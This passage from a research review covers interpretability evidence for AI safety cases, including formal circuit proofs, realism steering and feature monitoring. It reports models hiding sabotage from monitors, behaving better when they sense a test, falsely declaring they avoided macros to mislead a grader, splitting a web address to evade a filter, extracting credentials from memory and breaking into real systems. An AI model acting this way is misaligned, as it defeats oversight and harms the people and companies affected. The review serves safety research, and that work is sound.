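| Task | Whole work sessions, scored with a fixed yes-or-no question | The next word changes, but the outcome of the session does not |
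| Origin | Organisms made by different training methods, and natural flaws with known causes | The effect appears only in organisms made by one method |

The developer can't reuse the direction in a different model, because the two models' activations don't correspond. Instead, the developer has to use the same procedure on each model to find the direction and choose how strongly to suppress it. If the developer adjusts the procedure for each model until it works, success on the next model is weak evidence that the finding transfers.

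The predictions should include a size as well as a direction, such as "sabotage will rise by between 5 and 15 percentage points". They should also cover cases where a rival explanation predicts a different result, as Lieberum and colleagues did with random letters. CHIVE suggests also collecting predictions from someone who has read only the transcripts. If those are just as accurate, the finding about the model's internals has not improved the predictions for those cases.

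A finding that fails one prediction can still support a narrower claim. Lieberum and colleagues' explanation held when the punctuation changed but not when the answer labels did, so it could support a claim limited to questions with answers labelled A to D. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which a conclusion carries over to a new setting. A developer can do this only if they know how deployment differs from the test, which is hardest when users are looking for inputs that nobody anticipated.

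There are few naturally occurring examples of sabotage with known causes, but many of ordinary mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues have released their investigations of such mistakes, which developers could use to test ablation. In the randomNum case, the parameter names "max" and "min" mislead Gemma. A developer could look for the features through which the names cause the mistake, predict how often it will occur without those features, and then ablate them. Renaming the parameters almost eliminated the mistake, which gives the developer an independent result for comparison.

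## Can claims about a model's internals be proved?

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, while an experiment covers only the prompts a developer tests. To write such a proof, someone must first state exactly which inputs it covers and which property it proves.

Suppose a circuit leaves out one neuron, which adds nothing to the output when the input x is below 0.95 and adds 20 × (x − 0.95) above that. A researcher who tests the circuit at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 finds a perfect match with the model. To prove how closely they match, the researcher instead calculates the most that the missing neuron could add anywhere between 0 and 1, which is 1. If the researcher allows a difference of at most 0.5, the circuit fails on that range, but it provably passes on the range from 0 to 0.97, where the difference never exceeds 0.4.

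Programs called neural network verifiers do this for whole networks. They calculate the range of values the output can take while the input stays within a stated region.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits in small image-recognition networks. It defines two properties a circuit can have. Let f(x) be the model's output on input x, and let c(x, a) be the circuit's output when the researchers hold everything outside the circuit at the values a.

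Input robustness means that the circuit matches the model throughout a region of inputs, Z:

|c(z, a) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

The value a is fixed, for example at zero, and δ is the largest difference the researchers allow. Z contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most ε in each pixel.

Patching robustness concerns the replacement values, which greatly affect a circuit's score in ordinary ablation experiments:

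|c(x, a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every a in A(Z)

This time x is one of the chosen images. A(Z) contains all the activations that the components outside the circuit produce when the model processes images from Z. A circuit with this property matches the model no matter which of those activations the researchers insert.

A verifier checks one network at a time, but both properties compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the circuit receives the chosen image and the model receives any image from the region. The model's activations then replace those of the components missing from the circuit, and the verifier compares the circuit's output with the model's normal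 output on the chosen image.

The search goes through the components one at a time, much as ACDC does with edges, and removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still has the property. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search while checking only the chosen images, three for each circuit. The table gives the results for input robustness. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

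| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampling | Average circuit size, proof | Sampling circuits that were robust | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Photographs of objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
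| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits are all robust by construction. Sampling took about a third of a second or less, but most of the circuits it produced failed on at least one image that looks almost identical to an original. Adding a few components was usually enough to prevent these failures.

How often the sampling circuits fail depends on the property being tested. For digits, the main test allowed the right answer's logit to differ by up to 2. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the right digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampling circuits passed.

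Patching robustness gave similar results. Circuits found with zero ablation passed in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the network, and those found with mean ablation passed in 33% to 63%. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of checks for the photograph network. A proved circuit for that network took 90 minutes on average and kept 66 of the 72 filters, so it hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

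Proving a match over a larger region also takes a larger circuit. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.005 to 0.05 for input robustness on digits, the average proved circuit grew from 15 of the network's 34 neurons to 29. The stronger guarantee therefore applied to a circuit that included most of the network.

### Which components must a circuit contain?

Removing components one at a time can make a circuit look larger or smaller than it needs to be. Suppose one neuron adds some amount to the output and another subtracts the same amount. Removing either neuron changes the output, so each looks necessary, but removing both changes nothing. If one component instead serves as a backup for another, removing either one alone may not change the output, so each looks unnecessary even though the circuit needs one of them.

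Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids the first problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions under which requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees this property. When the property holds, researchers can look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the model breaks the match. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. If A and B back each other up, they form a blocking set only as a pair.

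This formal property is similar to the necessity claim in a safety case, but it is weaker and takes a lot of computation to check. Testing groups of up to three neurons in the digit network took thousands of verifier runs per image. A necessity claim has to hold for every input in the region, but a blocking set only has to break the match on at least one input, so the behaviour could survive on the others.

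### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a model works to prove how accurate the model is. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, no neuron layers and about 8,300 parameters, judging by its dimensions.

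There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs (64⁴), so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of how the model works. A language model has far too many possible prompts to test this way.

The explanation is simple. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers barely matters. Gross and colleagues used the structure of the attention head to prove that a model handles a sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler ones, made from the sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one other. The proof then has to consider roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴. Further parts of the explanation shorten it again:

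| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Add further approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The models are equally accurate throughout, and only the guarantee gets weaker. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". A proof has to hold even if the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values would do the most harm, rather than zero or an average. The less an explanation leaves out, the less harm the proof has to allow for. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, so researchers can use its tightness to grade explanations. This grade is stricter than a faithfulness score because a lucky choice of replacement value cannot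 raise it.

Small errors are the main obstacle. If one part of a model adds a small error to the output and another part subtracts the same error, the two cancel. But a proof that doesn't capture this connection has to allow for the errors adding up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the head's matrices separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

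### Can the method grow?

Later work extended compact proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that a better explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) adds a formal proof for a neuron layer, a component that Gross and colleagues' models lacked.

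Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns a single set of features for many layers. In the main test, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual neuron layers but not for the whole model. This was partly because several features often drive the same neuron, so a proof that handles features one at a time has to allow for their interactions. Training the crosscoder to avoid this doubled the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input, from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, but the bounds for the whole model were still too loose to be useful.

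Another option is to accept a good estimate instead of a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, has pursued this approach. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average loss without running it on any samples. This could eventually help with failures too rare for sampling to find, but so far it covers only untrained networks, and an estimate can be wrong.

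Even tiny models are hard to explain fully. *AlgZoo* is ARC's collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. In the post introducing it, ARC writes that researchers probably need to find models with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand one with billions. The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), which narrated the post, mentions a 432-parameter model that ARC had failed to fully understand.

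### Proofs about parts of language models

Researchers can prove more about a large model if they look at one part at a time. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in GPT-2 small, including two that the published indirect-object circuit uses to detect a repeated name. They tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same word even if every number representing the prompt changed by up to 0.0005. They succeeded for one of those two heads on all 60 prompts and for the other on only one prompt. The second head was less reliable even without any change, behaving as its label suggests on only 36 of the prompts.

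These regions are too small to contain any text other than the original prompt. Even changes two to four times larger than they allow cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The proof for the first head therefore doesn't show what happens if someone changes a single word.

The method also works less well in deeper layers and larger models. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, Zhang, Huang and colleagues could certify 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91% of them. Each prompt took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, the calculation relies on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so those results are not strict proofs.

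Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions based on actual rewordings. In one example, the strongest features on a request concern growing a pathogen until someone swaps in synonyms. The strongest features then concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

They then bounded how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can depart from the parts of GPT-2 they replace. The gap was substantial at every layer and tended to grow in later ones. Retraining one autoencoder to make it easier to verify reduced its bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would remain among the strongest when the wording changed. This may be partly due to the model itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the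 time.

Verifiers could not yet track these regions through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff drew a new region at each layer around the activations from sampled rewordings. Another rewording could produce activations outside that region, so some of the uncertainty from sampling remains.

### What would a proof add to a safety case?

A sound proof covers every input in its region, so there is no worry that the developer tested the wrong inputs there. If the proof also covers patching, it removes some of the doubt about replacement values. Such a proof is about the strongest evidence an assessor could get for a claim about a component's effect on a small set of inputs.

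But a proof that a circuit matches a model doesn't show that either is safe. If the model commits sabotage, a faithful circuit reproduces the sabotage, so the developer still has to explain the circuit and argue that it is harmless. Even an empty circuit can meet the formal conditions, as happened in one of Hadad and colleagues' runs when the search removed every component.

A guarantee about average accuracy can hide rare failures, just as an average faithfulness score can. The guarantee of 95.3% accuracy for the number-comparing models allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't limit how serious they are.

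The choice of region is harder to fix. A region of small changes to known images or prompts is easy to define, but it leaves out the unfamiliar and adversarial prompts that a deployed model receives. A region large enough to include them would also contain many inputs for which the property is false or the bounds are too loose to prove it.

Nobody has a formula for "will not sabotage" either. The same command to delete a file can be routine maintenance or an attack, depending on what the file is for and what the model was asked to do. A developer could prove something narrower, such as that the probability of the deletion command stays below a set limit on every prompt in a region. The safety case would need a separate argument that this limit covers the sabotage people are worried about. It would also have to address sabotage spread over hundreds of steps, since these proofs cover a single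 run of the network.

Better verifiers, or AI systems that are good at finding proofs, may let researchers prove claims about much larger models. Researchers would still have to determine which region and property the safety case needs.

For now, proving claims about a monitor is more realistic than proving them about a whole model. Ladner and Althoff could verify autoencoders for single layers of a Llama model with one billion parameters. A developer might use similar methods to prove that no change within a stated range of activations can stop an alarm based on a particular feature from going off. But the proof would cover only features the autoencoder has learned, and Ladner and Althoff warn that even a faithful replacement can lack an unsafe feature.

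## How have AI developers used this evidence so far?

When Anthropic has used evidence from inside its models to argue that they are safe, that evidence has come from experiments and readouts, not proofs. At first it used almost none. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) finished a pilot "sabotage risk report" on Claude Opus 4, as practice for the arguments it expected to need for more capable models. Without using interpretability tools "in any significant way", it concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible.

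Anthropic could do without ablation and activation-patching evidence in its pilot because Opus 4 was bad at hiding things. Anthropic argued that the model was unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes, could not reliably conceal what it had done on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions. One of the tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an innocent main task and a harmful side task, and checks whether it can complete both without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could reason in writing first, it never managed to keep the side task out of its reasoning.

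All of this is behavioural evidence. Anthropic expected that near-future models might be able to subvert many of its assessments, and hoped interpretability tools would then give firmer assurance. It also said that if it had not already deployed similar models, it would have wanted more internal evidence that Opus 4 was not deliberately underperforming.

### The February 2026 Risk Report

Evidence from the model's internals played a small but definite role in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that the model would pursue consistently across many situations. Anthropic was less confident that the model had no context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in a narrow set of situations.

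Anthropic called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its assessments. It therefore ran most of the tests that were essential to its conclusions both with and without steering that suppressed the model's representations of being tested. It also made the tests more realistic, for example by using the real instructions and tools from its coding product, and drew heavily on records of real use.

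Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic judged it likely, though not certain, that this investigation would have caught coherent misaligned goals that were active in a wide range of contexts. It did not expect the investigation to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

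This is an expert judgement, not a measured detection rate. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from exercises in which Anthropic tried its auditing methods on model organisms:

- Human investigators identified the problem in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to be subtly misaligned and to make its flaw hard to discover.
- An automated audit found 7 of 10 quirks that researchers had given Claude Sonnet 3.5 through its instructions. One of the three it missed was a form of research sandbagging relevant to sabotage.
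- The same kind of audit rated four misaligned variants of Claude Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than their baselines. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, but also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four baselines.
- In the exercise with overt saboteurs, a human and an auditing agent found all three.

These exercises mostly tested the auditing process as a whole. For example, the audit that found seven quirks works by observing behaviour. A good overall score therefore doesn't show how often the internal methods would have succeeded alone. The organisms were also built from weaker models than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or most capable models.

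Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to draw definitive conclusions from them. It compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out that a person is being deceptive.

### How realism steering works

Anthropic calls its method for suppressing evaluation awareness realism steering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes the procedure:

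1. **Write matched prompts.** An automated pipeline writes pairs of prompts that are similar except for one concept. One set contrasts an agent that recognises a test with an agent that doesn't. A second set contrasts outputs that someone is monitoring with outputs that nobody is. A third contrasts an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't.
2. **Find the directions.** The researchers record the model's activations on both sides of each contrast and subtract one from the other. This gives three vectors, each with a part for every layer.
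3. **Set the scale.** They scale each vector so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer.
4. **Steer.** While the model goes through an audit, they subtract the vector at a strength of 0.1. This was roughly the most they could subtract before the model's outputs became noticeably strange.
5. **Run controls.** They repeat the audit with vectors from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. If these change the model's behaviour just as much, the effect has nothing to do with being tested.

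Ablating a neuron sets one activation to a chosen value. Realism steering changes many activations at every layer, because the researchers assume that the model represents being tested as a direction spread over them. Steering at every layer may also make later components less able to restore what the researchers removed earlier.

Ablation and steering also differ in how much they remove. Suppose the activation along the test direction is 12 when the model recognises a test and 2 when it doesn't. Ablating the direction to zero gives 0 in both cases. Steering by subtracting 10 gives 2 and −8. The 2 matches the activation in ordinary use, which is what the researchers want, but the −8 could lie outside the model's normal range. If stronger recognition raised the activation to 20, the same steering would leave 10, and the model might still treat the situation as a test. Researchers can't tell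 which of these has happened from the change in behaviour alone.

### What steering changed in Mythos Preview

Before steering, Anthropic measured how often Mythos Preview recognised its tests. It used a tool that describes activations in words, and excluded scenarios that openly mentioned testing. In 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits, the text or the activations showed evaluation awareness, usually without the model mentioning it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts from internal coding work, the tool found signs of awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns.

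Some audit scenarios, such as those about the model being shut down, produced awareness especially often. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on these scenarios. This is only weak evidence that awareness had no effect, because those scenarios differ from the others in many ways.

The steering experiments gave clearer results. Suppressing the three directions reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in helping people misuse it, with smaller increases in following harmful instructions from the company deploying it and in deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The steered model still misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

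The rise in misuse is good evidence that some of the model's caution in the audits depended on the representations Anthropic suppressed. The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would have had this effect. The small effects on deception and power-seeking are harder to interpret. The model may be honest whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Or the vectors may have captured only part of its evaluation awareness, or a strength of 0.1 may have been too weak to change its behaviour in those scenarios.

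A developer can't assume that a vector called "test awareness" captures all of the model's representations of being tested. Anthropic built a separate detector of evaluation awareness in a similar way, by subtracting average activations on matched prompts, and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the tool that describes activations in words. The two methods may detect different aspects of awareness, or one may be wrong.

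The experiments also used an early version of Mythos Preview and slightly different scenarios from the main audit. Anyone applying the results to the released model has to assume that later training did not change how the model represents or responds to tests.

### Would the method reveal a hidden flaw?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the system card, used these results in arguing that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have undermined Anthropic's risk assessment. The argument relied mainly on data from real use inside the company, where there is no test for the model to recognise, and less on steering. However, real use is less varied and less adversarial than an audit, so it may never trigger some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic relied on the audits to cover extreme situations, and on realism steering as some evidence that the model's good behaviour in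 those audits was not solely due to their seeming unreal.

It then conceded that it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect such misalignment. It also had not used steering in its most realistic audits, in which the model could use real tools on isolated computers.

For support, Anthropic cited *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua and colleagues, 2025), which provides the kind of positive control a test-validity claim needs. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. They first trained it on documents that described this behavior and named a cue that always meant a test. Then they rewarded it for using type hints in tests. Steering made the model write code as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present.

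Hua and colleagues also extracted their steering vector from the model before this training, so they couldn't have fitted it to the flaw they planted. This makes the result more relevant to a developer who doesn't know what flaw to look for.

But writing type hints is harmless, and the researchers had taught the model a simple connection between that habit and tests. A model that concealed sabotage might represent tests differently, or might rely on several signs that it was unobserved. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had shown that the result applied to its own setting. A more direct test would be to train a version of Mythos Preview to commit sabotage only when it believes it is in real use, then see whether a team that doesn't know about the sabotage can bring it out by steering.

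### The model organism that the audit missed

Anthropic's most recent exercise showed another way an audit can fail. Researchers trained a model to start inserting bugs into code once it had worked in several separate sessions with the same external memory file. The alignment audit failed to detect this behavior, even though the researchers had not trained the model to conceal it or avoid talking about it.

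Realism steering would probably not have helped. The model needed a certain history in its memory file to show the flaw, and persuading it that an audit was real would not have supplied that history. Steering can only address good behaviour that results from the model recognising the test. If the test lacks the conditions that trigger the flaw, the model may behave well with and without steering, and the matching results may wrongly reassure the developer.

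Anthropic's monitoring of internal use did detect the model's harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data that had produced it. Anthropic also noted that its staff were not using models in the way that triggered the flaw, although a new tool could change that. It considered the result consistent with its view that audits may miss behaviour that is rare in the situations they cover. That view is reasonable, but it means the safety argument depends heavily on monitoring to catch this kind of flaw.

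### Steering a model before it does damage

Anthropic also used steering to study why Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Researchers took real transcripts from internal coding work, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had an earlier version of the model continue from there many times. They measured how steering changed the rate of destructive actions.

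Surprisingly, strengthening directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Strengthening directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did directions for traits such as "cautious" and "analytical". Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and think.

Anthropic also looked at unsteered transcripts to check whether the model uses the same mechanism there. The positive directions were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless responses in similar transcripts, and the negative and cautious directions were less active. Because the two results agree, this is one of the better-supported causal findings in Anthropic's reports, though it describes an average effect in one kind of work.

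Another experiment shows a risk of controlling a model with a single feature. A user asked the model to submit a signed code change but didn't give it the signing credentials. The model searched the computer for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time.

Suppressing the feature and amplifying it both reduced the search for credentials. The model didn't consider searching the memory when the feature was suppressed, and worked on the task by ordinary means. When the feature was amplified, it often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour before stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky idea and the fact that it is bad,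 so moderate amplification makes the idea more available and stronger amplification produces a refusal.

In another context, suppressing the feature might remove the recognition that would have led the model to refuse. A developer who had only suppressed it might have concluded that the feature simply causes the behaviour and that less of it is always safer. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed in the later stages of training, so a result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

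### Readouts without interventions

Much of Anthropic's evidence from model internals comes from reading activations without changing them. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set, then grouped them and reviewed the most worrying ones. This resembles the monitor in the 2024 sketch for ASL-4 models, and Anthropic met one of the sketch's conditions by never using the feature activations directly as a training signal. However, it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor had revealed, so the monitoring could still influence later versions indirectly.

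In one flagged case, a training task required the model to delete files, but it had no deletion tool because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The solution worked, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

In another case, the model was told not to use macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added an unused line to its code declaring that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and a trick to mislead it, though the model had written nothing about either. Anthropic noted that it had not tested whether this hidden awareness of a grader affected the model's output. In principle, a simple test would be to suppress the representation of the grader and see whether the false declaration disappears.

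The same question applies to a case from the August 2026 Risk Report, described by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026). Anthropic asked an agent running Claude Mythos 5 to get data from a public web page but prohibited it from using the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent split the web address into pieces to get past it, and called this a harmless connection check in its written reasoning. Anthropic decoded the agent's activations and concluded that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

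The actions already make that conclusion plausible, since someone who only wants to check a connection has little reason to disguise an address. The decoded activations add some support. But tools that decode activations rarely identified the cause of a behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, so a decoded intention is better treated as a hypothesis to test.

### The reports after Mythos Preview

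In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to describe alignment risk as "very low". By August it had raised its rating to "low". In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests in which models had acted on real computers.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) set out its argument about misalignment in more detail than the February report. It gave four sub-claims to support the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely. Three concerned experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, and the training of the models the report covered. The fourth, Claim 3.4, was that such misalignment was "unlikely given our alignment assessment". Even if internal evidence greatly strengthened that assessment,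 it would strengthen only one of the four sub-claims.

Anthropic acknowledged in the report, as it had in February and April, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed and that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Cheema objected that in the later audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic barely estimated how much evaluation awareness had changed the model's behaviour. Realism steering is designed to estimate this effect.

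In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic had found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. After a fourth came to light, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

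In all four cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models may have behaved badly because they thought the situation was a test, whereas realism steering is used to find models that behave well for that reason.

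The incidents could therefore be a useful test of the method. A developer could cut off each transcript just before the break-in, suppress the model's representation of being in a test, and see whether the model becomes more likely to stop. If it does, that would be evidence that steering can change what a frontier model believes about its situation in a case where the belief mattered. If it doesn't, the vector may be wrong, or the model might have attacked a real company anyway.

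### What METR could check

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. In the 2025 pilot, METR had almost no internal evidence to assess, but its questions revealed a misunderstanding within Anthropic about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts, which would make its reasoning less reliable as evidence. The review helped speed up changes in Anthropic's practice.

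In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor internal work. The system checks what a model writes and does, not its activations. The best human-devised attack strategy evaded it almost every time, but most of the others failed. Realism steering also needs this kind of adversarial test, with an outside team building models whose flaws the method is supposed to reveal.

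METR's review of the August report had a narrower scope. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers working only from a report can judge whether a conclusion follows from an experiment, but they can't rerun the experiment at another steering strength or with different control vectors. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. They expected the terms of future work to differ.

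How much this matters depends on what else supports the decision to deploy. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined Anthropic's claim that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. The writer did not consider such assessments critical yet, because models at that level of capability seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. That reason weakens as models become more capable.

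### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model is unable to scheme successfully, an argument that doesn't require internal evidence. Internal evidence could still help address one defeater, the possibility that the model is failing the ability tests on purpose. A developer could suppress the model's evaluation awareness during those tests and see whether its scores rise.

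Researchers at OpenAI have studied evaluation awareness mainly through models' behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen compared how models behave in tests with how they behave in similar real use. This measures the difference directly, without assumptions about how a model represents being tested, but it works only for behaviour that is common enough to appear in real use and that a developer can tolerate. Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, have so far only proposed using circuits from specially trained sparse models in safety cases.

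Anthropic's reasoning is closer to Hsu and Arnesen's than its use of steering might suggest, because it also relies first on evidence from real use. It uses evidence from model internals for extreme situations that real use doesn't cover, where that evidence is also hardest to check.

### Which claims has the evidence reached?

The table shows which kind of claim (effect, test validity, necessity or absence) each of Anthropic's uses came closest to supporting.

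| Use | Nearest claim | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Mythos Preview before destructive actions | Effect | Evidence from the released model and other kinds of work |
| Realism steering in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Test validity | A positive control in a comparable model with a dangerous flaw |
| Open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6 | Absence, but only of goals active in many contexts | A measured detection rate for the internal methods |
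| Decoded activations from Mythos 5 | None, because nobody intervened | An experiment that changes the decoded content |

Only the effect claim has solid support. The investigation of Opus 4.6 was meant to support a stronger claim, but Anthropic said only that the investigation would probably have found one kind of goal if the model had one. That is much weaker than showing that the model contains no mechanism for sabotage.

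None of these uses shows that a feature is necessary for a behaviour, as the monitor in the 2024 sketch would require. The credential search comes closest in form, since suppressing one feature made the behaviour less common. But that result concerns a single transcript, and the same feature could also make the model refuse.

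## How much weight should an assessor give this evidence?

Safety engineers have developed methods over decades for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Most of these methods don't depend on what the evidence is about, so an assessor can apply them to an ablation experiment as well as to a strength test on a bridge.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) notation, an argument links each claim to the evidence or narrower claims beneath it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has similar parts under other names. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used GSN.

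Writers on AI sometimes present evidence for a claim without the argument that connects the two. Feakins and colleagues cite Goemans and colleagues' template for hacking risk, which gives only evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Leaving out the argument when the evidence is an ablation result would hide most of the assumptions, because they concern the step from the measurement to the claim.

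Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a stricter version of CAE in which every reasoning step should be deductive, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the claim above them must be true too (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). Evidence can't guarantee a claim in this way, so engineers ask whether it makes the claims at the bottom of the diagram credible enough. Requiring deductive steps makes assumptions easier to see. For example, "the feature was active in every test" doesn't guarantee "the feature will be active in deployment", so the developer has to add and support a claim that the tests represent deployment.

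Assessors weigh evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, suppose a model's sabotage stops when the developer ablates a feature. This is only weak evidence that the feature drives sabotage until the developer has shown that the model can still program, because the ablation could also have stopped the sabotage by damaging that ability.

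Assessors then search for defeaters and record how the developer dealt with each one. They may also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends counter-cases as a way to reduce confirmation bias, and warns that no single number can capture confidence in a safety case. Some engineers do count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that would be 9|10 for a developer who has resolved nine defeaters out of ten. But the score doesn't measure how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the unresolved one might invalidate the case.

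Some doubts will remain, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts them into doubts about the logic, the evidence, the surrounding world, and steps that are logically valid but unsound in context. An example of the last kind is "the deployed model works like our model organisms, and the alarm works on them, so it will work on the deployed model". This argument is valid, but its first premise may be false.

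Someone with the authority to decide then has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it. British regulators expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company can stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### What the external reviewers found

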